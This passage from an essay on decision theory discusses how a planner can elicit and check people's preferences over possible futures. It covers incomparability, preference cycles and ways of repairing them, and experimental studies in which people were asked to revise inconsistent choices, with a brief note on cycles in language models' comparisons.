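A refusal never proves that someone gives absolute priority to avoiding torture. Someone who refuses a one-in-a-million chance of torture may just think it extremely bad, and might accept one in a trillion. Only accepting a risk settles the question, by ruling out absolute priority. The planner therefore has to ask about tiny probabilities, which people tend to distort. Few people have any feeling for the difference between one in a billion and one in a trillion. Behaviour may be more informative. Anyone who drives to a pharmacy for headache pills accepts a small risk of an agonising injury, which suggests that few people apply absolute priority to risks, even if they say they would apply it to certain outcomes.

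Knutsson also describes a way to test the priority without lotteries. The planner arranges pains in a series from torture down to a mild headache, with only a small difference between neighbours, and finds the last pain of which some amount is at least as bad as the torture. The torture is worse than any amount of the next pain, so that amount of the earlier pain must also be worse than any amount of the next one, which is barely milder.

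Many people find it hard to believe that there is such a break, although some philosophers accept it. Justin Klocksiem places it between mere discomfort, such as a hangnail, and real pain, such as having the hangnail yanked out. If a respondent denies that there is any break, her answers may be inconsistent, or some neighbouring pains may be incomparable, which the argument rules out by assuming completeness. If some are incomparable, the argument shows only that no amount of the milder pain is worse than a certain amount of the more severe one.

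### States that are hard to imagine or that change people's values

Chang's coffee drinker can trust her own judgement because she has tasted both drinks. Nobody has that kind of experience to draw on when judging a future in which the townspeople have a sense that no human has ever had. A respondent who compares that future with C can only judge what she imagines, perhaps something like sharper eyesight. She is very plausibly just ignorant here, but the planner has no information that would change that.

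A future can also be easy to imagine and still change the values by which people judge it. Suppose that in future F the forest is gone, incomes are high, and schools have taught everyone to be indifferent to nature. A respondent who loves the forest thinks F is worse than C, but if she had grown up in F, she would think it better. Chang holds that every comparison must be made in some respect, and the respondent could compare F and C by her present values or by the values she would have in F. The planner can ask about each separately, but the answers may conflict, and neither shows which set of values the planner should use. Armstrong's penalty for morally ambiguous worlds would keep a planner away from F without answering that question.

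### What a forced choice records

A forced choice hides most of these difficulties. A respondent who has no preference between two futures may choose at random or follow a habit, such as always picking the option on the left. When the planner varies the order of the options, both behaviours look like an even split. Dzhafarov and Perry explain that perception researchers conventionally treat a 50:50 split as the point at which two stimuli seem equal. That is reasonable for the sweetness of coffee, but a choice between the pyramids and the panda could produce the same split even if the two don't seem equal to the respondent.

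Let B+ be future B with $100 more income. Suppose a respondent compares each pair of B, B+ and C thirty times. She always prefers B+ to B, and chooses at random when C is one of the options. The Bradley-Terry model fits her answers as follows.

| Question | Her answers | Share predicted by the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| B+ or B? | B+ 30 times, B never | B+ 82% |
| B+ or C? | 15 times each | B+ 68% |
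| C or B? | 15 times each | C 68% |

The model places C exactly halfway between B and B+. If she values each extra dollar equally, C is worth exactly $50 more than B. She never stated this exact exchange rate. The model derived it from her inability to decide between four years of life and 30 km² of forest.

If she instead always picks the future with the longer life expectancy when she is unsure, she will choose B over C thirty times out of thirty, and the model will make the opposite error of inferring a strong preference. Absolute priority also produces unanimous answers, and the gap the model fits to them means as little as the one between A and D.

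### Other ways to answer

The simplest remedy is an "equal" button. It spares the respondent from guessing when two options are close, but it also lets her avoid any question that takes effort. Luce's coffee drinker could honestly press "equal" for all 400 neighbouring pairs, and software that treats equality as transitive would then wrongly rate five cubes as equal to one. Allowing a margin, as in the heart transplant survey, avoids this mistake, but it does not help with B and C, which are hard to compare for reasons other than closeness in value.

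A separate "cannot compare" button would let her say so, but she would then have to tell equality from incomparability, which philosophers disagree about how to do. The planner can check by improving one option slightly and asking again, which takes at least one more question for each such pair. If a small improvement gives her a clear preference, the options were close. If several noticeable improvements do not, the options were probably incomparable or on a par.

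This button also makes the methods that save questions less effective. Merge sort can skip pairs because every answer puts one option above another. If she can't compare B with C or C with B+, the planner can't infer which of B and B+ she prefers, even though she has a clear preference. In the worst case, the planner would have to ask about every pair to learn that she can't compare any of them.

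The planner could instead keep the forced choice and ask how confident she is in each answer, so that the fitted model can give less weight to her guesses. This adds a second judgement to every question, and confidence ratings, like scores out of 100, lack a common unit. Low confidence may also mean that she lacks information, that the options are close or that she has no preference, and the rating doesn't show which. Chang's committee might be very confident that neither candidate is better, but it could not report this through a forced choice with a confidence rating.

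The most thorough approach is to keep a set of utility functions instead of one. The planner judges one future better only if every function in the set ranks it higher. Suppose the respondent's firm answers show that she values an extra year of life at between $1,000 and $4,000 of income and a square kilometre of forest at between $100 and $600, and she can't narrow either range. The four extra years in B are worth between $4,000 and $16,000, and the extra forest in C between $3,000 and $18,000, so some functions rank B higher and others C. An extra $100 doesn't change this, as in the small-improvement argument. B would need more than $14,000 of extra income before every function ranked it above C, and would have to lose more than $13,000 before every function ranked it below.

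Wlodek Rabinowicz has proposed a similar account of parity, according to *Incommensurable Values*. On this account, one option is better than another if rationality requires us to prefer it, and two options are on a par if we may rationally prefer either.

A set of functions looks like the region of possible weights in the cutting-plane method. That method assumes the respondent has exact weights, so more questions should keep shrinking the region, but a set of functions should stop shrinking once it reaches the limits of her preferences. If the planner keeps asking forced-choice questions after that, her guesses will shrink the set to a single function that doesn't reflect her preferences. The planner therefore has to let her decline to answer, and has to decide which of her answers count as firm.

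The set also makes fewer predictions. If the ranges are very wide, the functions may agree only on obvious pairs like A and D. Representing someone with an absolute priority requires functions with two numbers per outcome, which complicates the calculations further.

A council still has to choose when the functions disagree. It could allow any future that no available alternative beats under every function, but a series of decisions that each follow this rule can leave the town worse off. A council that has planned for B+ may switch to C, since neither is better, and later switch from C to B for the same reason. The town then has $100 less average income than under B+, with no benefit in return. To prevent this, the council would have to remember the options it has given up and refuse any future that is worse than one of them.

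## Cycles in the answers: causes, detection and repair

Since no utility function fits a cycle, a planner who finds one has to work out its cause before deciding what to do about it. The respondent may have clicked on the wrong option once, or she may be following a rule that would produce the same cycle every time. Some philosophers think a few cycles are correct.

### Rules that lead in a circle

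Suppose a respondent picks whichever of two futures does better on more features, as some people do when they choose between kidney patients. The numbers in brackets are each future's scores on the features, where 3 is the best.

| Future | Average income | Life expectancy | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $50,000 (3) | 80 years (2) | 10 km² (1) |
| Y | $40,000 (1) | 82 years (3) | 20 km² (2) |
| Z | $45,000 (2) | 78 years (1) | 40 km² (3) |

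Y has longer lives and more forest than X, so she picks Y. Z has a higher income and more forest than Y, so she picks Z. But X has a higher income and longer lives than Z, so she picks X. Her answers form a cycle, although she applied her rule correctly each time.

The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern in elections in 1785, with voters in place of features. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, applies it to value and notes that the scores stay the same in every comparison, so the cycle comes entirely from how the rule combines them. Muñoz doesn't defend the rule, because it ignores the size of each advantage. If X's average income rose to $5 million, Y would still win by two features to one. The rule is therefore a poor account of which future is better, but a respondent who is tired by her fiftieth question might well use it.

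Ignoring small differences can also lead in a circle. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles to bring this out.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed each prize as a number but each chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore this small difference and choose the larger prize. But he expected them to notice the difference in chance between a and e, and choose e. In effect, this rule applies a semiorder to the chance of winning and uses the prize to break ties.

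Of the 18 Harvard students in a preliminary session, the eight who showed signs of this pattern came back for five weekly sessions, in which they judged every pair 20 times. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the cycles were statistically significant for five. One student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time. Another described the rule almost exactly as Tversky had imagined it, but wasn't sure whether it could produce cycles. When Tversky explained transitivity to the participants, they were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it.

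Tversky was looking for people and gambles that would produce cycles, so the experiment shows that cycles can occur but is weak evidence of how common they are. The spacing of the gambles also mattered. In a short test of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern with these gambles, six did when the gaps in the chance of winning were twice as large, and eight did when the gaps between prizes were smaller.

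The philosopher Larry Temkin gives an everyday example, which Muñoz analyses in a similar way. Temkin could have no fireplace, a basic one for $800 or a better one for $1,100. The basic one seemed worth $800, and the better one worth an extra $300. But $1,100 seemed too much to spend on any fireplace, so having none seemed better than having the more expensive one.

### Might some cycles be correct?

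Temkin and another philosopher, Stuart Rachels, argue that some cycles survive careful thought. Their spectrum arguments use a series of pains like the one in the previous section, running from torture to a mild headache, and rest on three claims:

1. Any pain is better than a slightly milder one that lasts many times as long.
2. A series of such small steps leads from torture to a mild headache.
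3. Two years of torture are worse than a mild headache of any length.

The first two claims imply that each pain in the series is better than the next. If "better than" is transitive, the torture is better than a very long headache, which contradicts the third claim. Temkin and Rachels find all three claims more convincing than transitivity and conclude that "better than" is not transitive. In their view, a respondent who gives these answers has described the pains correctly, and a planner who removes the cycle introduces an error.

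The main reply is that at least one of the claims is false and that we can explain why it seems true. If the series has twenty steps and each pain lasts five times as long as the one before, the headache lasts about 190 trillion years. Nobody can imagine this, so we probably judge a headache of a few months or years instead. The first claim may be mistaken too. At each step, we may notice the large change in duration and ignore the small change in intensity, as Tversky's students ignored small differences in probability. But twenty of these small changes in intensity turn torture into a headache.

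This reply seems strong, but it doesn't tell a planner which of the three claims to give up.

 

Temkin also suggests that the value of an outcome can depend on what it is compared with. Take three versions of a town:

- **Small** has 1,000 people with a wellbeing of 10 each.
- **Mixed** has the same 1,000 people and another 1,000 with a wellbeing of 4, whose lives are still worth living.
- **Equal** has 2,000 people with a wellbeing of 8 each.

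Temkin judges Small better than Equal, Equal better than Mixed, and Mixed at least as good as Small, since Mixed only adds people whose lives are worth living. Handfield replies in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that these judgements come from three different menus of options. When all three towns are available, one of them may be best, and "better than" can be transitive within any fixed menu. But adding a third town may then reverse the order of the other two. Pairwise comparison changes the menu with every question, so it could produce this cycle even if the respondent would rank the three towns consistently when she saw them together.

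### The money pump

The standard argument against cyclic preferences is that a trader could exploit them. Suppose the respondent who counts features starts with X.

1. The trader offers her Y in exchange for X and $1. She prefers Y, so she accepts.
2. The trader offers her Z for Y and $1, and she accepts again.
3. The trader offers her X for Z and $1. She accepts, and now has what she started with but is $3 poorer.

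The best-known weakness of this argument is that it assumes she doesn't look ahead. Suppose she knows all three offers in advance, and that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. She sees that if she accepts the second offer, she will also accept the third and end up with X. She prefers Y to X, so she refuses the second offer and keeps Y, having paid only $1.

Wlodek Rabinowicz found a version that works even against someone who looks ahead. The trader makes three offers regardless of her answers, each to sell her the next future in the cycle. She will accept the last offer whichever future she holds, so refusing an earlier one would leave her one place further back at the end, with a future she likes less. She therefore accepts all three and pays $3 to end up with X, although she foresaw this. She could avoid it by resolving in advance to refuse, but she would then have to act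 against her preferences. Handfield notes that people with incomplete preferences can avoid it more easily, because they need only an extra rule like the council's in the previous section.

The money-pump argument has limited force here because nobody can sell a respondent the future of a town. It matters more to a council that, if X, Y and Z are all available, she considers each worse than one of the others, so the council can't use her preferences to choose among them. Transitivity guarantees that at least one option on a finite list is not worse than any other.

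### Counting cycles

Three options form three pairs, which a person can answer in eight ways. Two of the eight are cycles, one in each direction, so someone who answers at random gives cyclic answers to a quarter of all triples.

A planner who has asked about every pair doesn't need to check each triple separately. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one option beats both of the others. An option with a wins does this in a(a − 1)/2 triples, one for each pair of options it beat. Adding these up over all options gives the number of triples without a cycle, so

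number of cyclic triples = C(n,3) − sum of a(a − 1)/2,

where C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 is the total number of triples. Five options form ten triples.

| Wins of the five options | Triples without a cycle | Cyclic triples |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 6 + 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 0 |
| 4, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 6 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 8 | 2 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 | 5 |

The count also detects longer cycles, because any cycle in a full set of forced choices includes at least one cyclic triple, but it fails when pairs are missing. If the planner asks only about neighbouring sizes of forest, or uses merge sort, there may be no complete triple to check.

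Five options are too few for a convincing test of consistency. Of the 1,024 ways to answer all ten pairs, 120 give a ranking with no cycles, so someone who tosses a coin for each answer will look perfectly consistent about 12 per cent of the time. With ten options, the chance is about one in ten million. A planner with a list of 1,000 futures could therefore pick ten at random and ask about all 45 pairs.

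### Slips and true cycles

A few cyclic triples don't prove that a person's preferences are cyclic. Suppose she truly prefers A to B to C but gives the wrong answer to each question with probability e. She produces a cycle if she gets only the A-C question wrong, or if she gets only that question right. The total probability is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

If a person answers each question wrongly with probability e, independently of her other answers, a share e(1 − e) of triples will be cyclic. That is 9 per cent when one answer in ten is wrong. If she answers the same question twice, the chance that her answers differ is 2e(1 − e). If slips are the only cause of cycles, the share of cyclic triples should therefore be about half the share of repeated questions on which people change their answer.

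Asking every question many times and looking at the majorities can filter out slips. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if a person chooses A over B and B over C, each at least half the time, she also chooses A over C at least half the time. Tversky used this test because someone with a single ranking who makes occasional mistakes will pass it, given enough repetitions.

But a person can fail the test without ever having a cyclic preference. Suppose her priorities change from day to day, and she ranks the futures A, B, C on a third of days, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest. She then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. These majorities form a cycle, although her answers on any one day do not. The test can also miss real cycles. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half the days, and the reverse on the rest, every pair comes out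 at 50 per cent and she passes.

Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Risky decision making*, therefore looked at each person's whole pattern of answers. They used three gambles:

- **Good:** a 90 per cent chance of $96, a 5 per cent chance of $14 and a 5 per cent chance of $12.
- **Middle:** a 90 per cent chance of $96 and a 10 per cent chance of $12.
- **Bad:** an 85 per cent chance of $96, a 5 per cent chance of $90 and a 10 per cent chance of $12.

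The gamble Good is plainly better than Middle, which is plainly better than Bad. But when 100 people first compared Good with Bad directly, they chose Bad 64 per cent of the time. Anyone who chose Bad over Good, but noticed which gamble was better in the two simpler comparisons, would have given answers that form a cycle.

The researchers asked each question in two versions with slightly different amounts of money. A person with a true cycle should usually show it in both versions, whereas slips rarely produce the same cycle twice. In the first round of questions, 13 people gave the predicted cycle in one version and 17 in the other, but only three did so in both. Under a model with a separate error rate for each question, an estimated 8 per cent of people had a true cycle, which was not significantly different from zero. By the last round, the estimate was zero. Only one person showed the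 cycle persistently.

Birnbaum and colleagues also list several attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment that did not find his pattern, and argue that a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced his data. His students may still have had cyclic preferences, but these findings make his results much weaker evidence that such preferences are common.

One possible objection is that everyone saw the same gambles, which may have suited only a few people. To address this, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2013), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured how each of 54 students valued money, using Wakker and Deneffe's tradeoff method, and then built 14 triples of gambles for each student. They chose the triples so that theories in which people anticipate regret would predict a cycle. Between 5.6 and 18.6 per cent of students gave cyclic answers, depending on the triple, with an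 average of about 10 per cent. The predicted cycles were no more common than cycles in the opposite direction. When the students saw some questions again, they changed 27 per cent of their answers, so slips alone could have produced cycles in about 13 per cent of cases.

Together, these studies suggest that most cycles in choices between simple gambles are slips. Cyclic preferences could be more common with world states, because they have more features and are harder to compare, which gives people more reason to use shortcuts such as counting features.

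Cycles also occur when language models compare world states, but Mazeika and colleagues found that they were rarer in larger models. In triples sampled from their 500 outcomes, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent for the largest. On their logarithmic measure, where lower means fewer cycles, GPT-4o scored −1.61 and random answers scored −0.484. As with the held-out predictions, the variety of the list makes this result less impressive, because outcomes that are far apart in value rarely form a cycle.

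### Spreading the contradiction or reversing an answer

Suppose the planner finds a cycle and also knows how strong each preference is. The respondent prefers A to B by 3 points, B to C by 2 and C to A by 1. Least squares looks for the values a, b and c that come closest to all three answers, by making this sum as small as possible:

(a − b − 3)² + (b − c − 2)² + (c − a − 1)².

With three options, the planner can do this by hand.

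1. Add the strengths around the circle: 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. If they came from a utility function, the total would be 0, because the ups and downs would cancel.
2. Divide the total by the number of answers: 6/3 = 2. This is the circular part of each answer.
3. Subtract it from each strength. A is now better than B by 1, B and C are tied, and C is better than A by −1, which means that A is better than C by 1.

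The result puts A one point above B and C. Mathematicians call this method the Hodge decomposition. It splits any set of preference strengths uniquely into a part that fits a utility function and a part made up only of cycles. With more options, the cycles overlap, but a computer can still find the split quickly using the kind of linear regression that Moss used on the research values.

The method also measures how serious the contradiction is. The squares of the original strengths sum to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14, and those of the circular part to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, so by this measure about 86 per cent of her answers is circular. The planner should be very reluctant to use the resulting scale, even though it looks as tidy as any other.

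The alternative is to reverse as few answers as possible. Reversing any one of the three breaks the cycle, so the planner needs another way to choose which one. Reversing the weakest answer, C over A, gives the ranking A, B, C. For ten options, a computer can check all 3,628,800 possible rankings to find the one that reverses the fewest answers. But the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast on every long list.

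Both methods put A first, but they rank B and C differently because they make different assumptions about the respondent's errors. Least squares assumes that every answer is slightly wrong, so it adjusts all of them and ends with B and C tied, although she said she preferred B by 2. Reversing one answer assumes that she made only one mistake. That makes sense for a careless click, particularly if the answer was weak or hurried, but less sense if she was weighing difficult tradeoffs and could easily have been a little off each time.

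Neither assumption suits the respondent who counts features. In each comparison, her preferred future wins by two features to one, so her three preferences are equally strong. Least squares makes X, Y and Z equal, and there is no weakest answer to reverse. The planner would learn more by asking her how much each feature matters.

Least squares can also reconcile contradictory ratios. For example, Misha Yagudin's answers for Sempere put item M at 400 times the value of item J through a chain of three comparisons, but at 33 times when the two were compared directly. These four answers form a loop, and least squares spreads the discrepancy equally among them on a logarithmic scale, changing each by a factor of (400/33)^(1/4), or about 1.87. The direct answer rises from 33 to about 62. The three answers in the chain fall from 2, 100 and 2 to about 1.07, 53.6 and 1.07, which also multiply to about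 62.

The geometric mean of 400 and 33, which is 115, gives the chain as much weight as the direct answer. Least squares gives the chain less weight because it contains three answers, each of which could be wrong. This assumes that all four answers are equally reliable. If Yagudin found it much harder to compare M with J than to compare neighbouring items, the direct answer should count for less and the result should be higher. The repair also changes his answer for M and L, from one being twice as valuable as the other to the two being almost equal.

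Models fitted to plain choices can produce the same kind of compromise without being designed to. In one small experiment, a programmer used the Bradley-Terry formula to train a neural network on pairwise choices from a ranked list. With consistent answers, the network recovered the ranking and spaced the options about evenly. It still recovered the order when a tenth of the choices were random. When some of the answers formed a loop, the network assigned almost the same utility to the options in the loop.

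The programmer hoped that nearly equal utilities might be a useful result for options in a cycle, because people may go in circles mainly when options are close in value. That is plausible when the cycle comes from slips. But someone who firmly prefers Y to X, Z to Y and X to Z will also get three nearly equal utilities, even if she never hesitates. As with unanimous votes, the fitted gap may then be a poor measure of how much the options differ in value to her.

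### Several orderings in one respondent

Both repairs assume a single ranking behind the answers. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested the idea that a respondent may instead have several consistent rankings and use a different one each time.

The researchers asked seven language models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas about a runaway car, the populations of 50 American cities and the half-lives of 50 isotopes. The models judged every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings. They then checked the answers for strong stochastic transitivity, which is stricter than the weak version. It requires that if A beats B 70 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent, A beats C at least 70 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry model and Thurstone's equal-variance model both imply this condition.

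In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for a single ranking with this kind of random error to explain, and they remained when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed. One model, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

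The test doesn't rule out every model with a single ranking. The version Mazeika and colleagues used, in which each outcome has its own spread, can violate the strong condition. For example, A may beat B almost every time because judgements of both are steady, but beat C only 60 per cent of the time because judgements of C vary wildly. But this model can't violate the weak condition, so it can't explain the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

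Chawla and colleagues next fitted a model with up to five rankings. For each answer, it picks one ranking at random, with some more likely than others, and then applies the Bradley-Terry formula with an added chance of a random guess. In most cases, it predicted choices in pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single ranking did. The improvement was largest for the moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city populations. The effective number of rankings varied from one to almost five, depending on the task and the model being tested.

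These rankings may not represent different sets of values. In human answers to the same moral dilemmas, the largest component, with 59 per cent of the weight, protected children and pregnant women, while another, with 26 per cent, protected doctors and executives. But those answers came from many people, so they don't show that any one person holds both views. In the factual tasks, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest American city, third of the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This confusion about a fact produces the same statistical pattern as a conflict of values. The researchers add that correlated errors could produce it too, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

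If a person really has several rankings, her answers may contain no mistakes for the planner to correct. The planner still has to turn the rankings into one decision, and a majority vote among them may not help because it can also produce a cycle, as it did for the respondent whose priorities changed from day to day.

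## Asking people to revise inconsistent answers

A planner who repairs a cycle by formula has to guess which answers were wrong. The alternative is to show the respondent the contradiction and let her deal with it:

1. The planner collects her answers. Suppose they include a cycle among futures A, B and C.
2. The planner checks the answers against a principle, in this case transitivity.
3. The planner shows her the three answers together and explains that no ranking fits them.
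4. She changes an answer, gives up the principle or keeps both.

If a respondent changes an answer, she presumably regards it as a mistake. If she gives up transitivity, she agrees with Temkin and Rachels that some cycles are correct. If she keeps both her answers and transitivity, her response is harder to interpret, because she may be tired, unsure which answer to change, or convinced that transitivity holds in general but not here.

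### Paying people to choose their principles

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested six axioms, including transitivity and independence, on 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They first asked which axioms people wanted to follow, and used money to encourage honest answers. Participants saw each axiom as a rule, drawn with coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Under the rule for transitivity, if a participant chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters would pick A over C for her. She could accept the rule or make that last choice herself. One randomly selected decision from the whole experiment determined her payment, so accepting a rule she disagreed with could cost her money.

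Some people might accept any rule to save effort or to please the experimenters. Nielsen and Rehbeck therefore also offered "control axioms", each the opposite of a real one. Under the control for transitivity, someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C instead of A. Eighty-three per cent of participants accepted transitivity and 11 per cent accepted its opposite. The averages across all six axioms were about 85 and 11 per cent.

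Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries, which the researchers had designed to provoke violations of the axioms. People who had accepted an axiom violated it no less often than people who had not. The rates were 30 and 24 per cent respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

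| Response | All six axioms (468 conflicts) | Transitivity (41 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the axiom | 47% | 66% |
| Dropped the axiom | 13% | 5% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 17% |
| Made other changes | 3% | 12% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. Their figures for transitivity seem to support this best, but their online appendix shows that 32 of the 41 conflicts arose in a series of six questions about one lottery, which paid $25 with a 75 per cent chance and $5 otherwise. Each question asked people to choose between this lottery and a different sure sum, from $14 to $16.50. Someone who prefers the lottery to $15 but prefers $14.50 to the lottery has violated transitivity, assuming that she prefers more money to less. Few people would defend such a pair of answers once they noticed it. Only nine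 conflicts involved three different lotteries, and people changed their choices to fit the axiom in five of them, which is very little evidence about how a respondent would react to a cycle among futures A, B and C.

Fatigue may explain some of the conflicts that participants left unresolved. They left 31 per cent unresolved the first time an axiom came up and 40 per cent the last time, although this rise could be chance. The rise was clearer, from 33 to 65 per cent, in another version of the experiment, where participants had to pay $1 to make a choice themselves instead of following a rule.

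### Reconsidering retirement plans

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, showed people contradictions in their answers without stating any axiom. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose between imaginary retirement investment plans that determined how much money they would have to live on each year from age 65. The same five plans appeared in several formats. One format could present a plan as two 50 per cent chances in a row, while another showed only the final outcomes and their 25 per cent chances.

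When students chose differently between the same two plans in two formats, the computer showed them both answers and asked whether the situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. If their answers within one format were cyclic, the computer told them it could not work out a ranking and invited them to number the plans from best to worst, or to tick a box if they did not want to rank them.

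Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students returned and repeated the whole procedure. In this group, conflicts between formats fell from 22.4 per cent of possible cases at the start of the first session to 8.4 per cent at the end of the second. Over the same period, the share of students' sets of ten comparisons that contained a cycle fell even more, from 38.1 per cent to 5.3 per cent. We would expect 88 per cent of sets to contain a cycle if the answers were decided by coin tosses.

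The method itself accounts for part of the fall in cycles, because numbering the plans removes any cycle, even if the numbers are random. The students' fresh answers at the second session are a better test. Each student compared all five plans in three formats. At the start, an average of 1.1 of the three contained a cycle. This fell to 0.1 during the first session but was back up to 0.8 when the second began a few weeks later.

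Students left about a quarter of the cycles unrevised. When the researchers asked why, students answered "I don't know what I prefer" 46 per cent of the time and that the plans were all equally good only 15 per cent of the time. A formula that gave every plan in the cycle the same value would have misrepresented these students' preferences.

### Evidence that violations are deliberate

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, examined 86 papers that cite Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and found that most use it as evidence that violations are mistakes, or as motivation for treating them that way. They then reanalysed the original data one axiom at a time, asking whether people were more willing to change their choices to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. They found a reliable difference for only two of the six axioms, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant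 alternatives, which requires that the choice between A and B does not depend on whether C is also available.

This does not show that people meant to violate the other four. One of them, consistency, requires only that people choose the same way when they see the same pair again. Participants changed their choices to fit it in 79 per cent of conflicts, the highest rate of all, but so few people had accepted its opposite that there were only seven conflicts for comparison. The favourable result for transitivity also has a weakness. The original experiment used the series of sure sums to test transitivity but not its opposite, so the comparison is mainly between obvious slips about money and harder choices among three lotteries.

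Bayle and colleagues also ran a new, preregistered online experiment with 451 Americans, testing only the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The axiom was accepted by 78 per cent of participants, and its opposite by 51 per cent. At least 29 per cent must therefore have accepted both, which suggests that many did not understand the rules or were not paying attention. People who had accepted the axiom and then violated it corrected 21 per cent of their violations on average, compared with 7 per cent for the opposite. In the original laboratory data, the corresponding figures were 71 and 17 per cent. People in both experiments therefore corrected a larger share of violations of the axiom than of its opposite, but in the online experiment they left most violations of the axiom uncorrected.

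Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, reached almost the opposite conclusion to Nielsen and Rehbeck. Herweg is at the University of Bayreuth, and the 237 participants took part in Bonn. The study covered transitivity and three other axioms, and used this classification:

- A violation was a **mistake** if the person ended up accepting the axiom and had changed her choices to fit it.
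- A violation was **intentional** if she ended up rejecting the axiom and still violated it.

Nearly 70 per cent of the violations in these two classes were intentional. For transitivity, the figure was 73 per cent.

Herweg and colleagues chose lotteries that give people a reason to violate the axioms. In this example, a single random draw determines what all three lotteries pay.

| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
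|---|---|---|---|
| K | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| L | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| M | €9 | €9 | €9 |

Someone who hates to miss out may choose L over K, because with K she might get €5 when she could have had €14. She may choose M over L, because with L she might get €3 instead of €9. But she may also choose K over M, because with M she might get €9 instead of €24. Her answers form a cycle, and she can defend each of them. A respondent comparing futures could reason similarly, by asking in each pair what the town would give up.

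### Why the studies disagree

Herweg and colleagues changed several parts of the original design at once.

| | Nielsen and Rehbeck | Herweg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Name for an axiom | Rule | Choice assistant |
| Opposite axioms | Included | Left out |
| Display of lotteries | Each lottery's prizes listed separately | What both lotteries pay on the same draw |
| Revision | One conflict at a time | All choices relevant to an axiom together, even if they fit it |
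| People who rejected the axiom at first | Not asked to revise | Asked to revise and counted |

The last difference matters most. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had not accepted an axiom at the start, the share of intentional violations fell by about 30 percentage points for every axiom (from 73 to 43 per cent for transitivity). The display seems to matter much less. Among a further 112 people who saw the lotteries in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, 83 per cent of clear violations of transitivity were intentional.

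Herweg and colleagues did not test the other changes separately. Leaving out the opposite axioms may have made the real ones less attractive, since "A over C" seems more sensible when shown next to a rule that picks C over A. Only 68 per cent of their participants accepted transitivity, compared with 83 per cent in Ohio, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Showing all the relevant choices together may also have led some people to see a repeated violation as a settled preference.

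It seems right to include people who reject an axiom from the start, because they are the most likely to violate it on purpose. But "intentional" is too strong a word for some of them. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that people who agree with a rule but expect to follow it anyway have little reason to accept it. Others may have rejected a rule because they did not understand it. In the Bonn experiment, participants also had to click a button before they could change anything. A person who rejected the rule, violated it and clicked through the revision screens therefore counted as violating it intentionally, whether or not she had thought about it.

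The best evidence that people deliberately reject an axiom comes from those who accepted it, saw that their choices violated it, and then dropped it and kept violating it. These cases make up 29 per cent of the intentional violations, which is too many to dismiss as confusion. But the 70 per cent figure probably overstates how often people reject these principles on reflection.

### Pleasing the experimenter

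The main objection to all such studies is that people may revise their answers for the wrong reasons. A respondent who sees two of her answers side by side may change one because she thinks the experimenter has caught her in an error. She may also give in to a principle because it sounds sensible when stated briefly.

The opposite axioms in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment test for simple obedience. If people wanted to follow any rule from an authority, they would have accepted the opposites too and changed their choices to fit them. When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a real axiom, they kept the axiom and changed the choices 79 per cent of the time, compared with only 36 per cent for an opposite axiom.

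This pattern disappeared in a larger online experiment, in which Nielsen and Rehbeck asked 500 people about independence, the axiom in Allais's example. People changed their choices to fit the axiom in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31 per cent as well. Their revisions in favour of independence are therefore not evidence that they found it convincing.

Benjamin and colleagues add that testing people with an absurd rule doesn't show whether they would give in to one that merely sounds sensible. A short statement of an axiom makes its logic obvious but hides reasons for violating it, such as regret. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that later experiments could include rules that are only mostly true. For world states, a good candidate is "Choose the future that is better on more features", which sounds reasonable but can produce circular choices.

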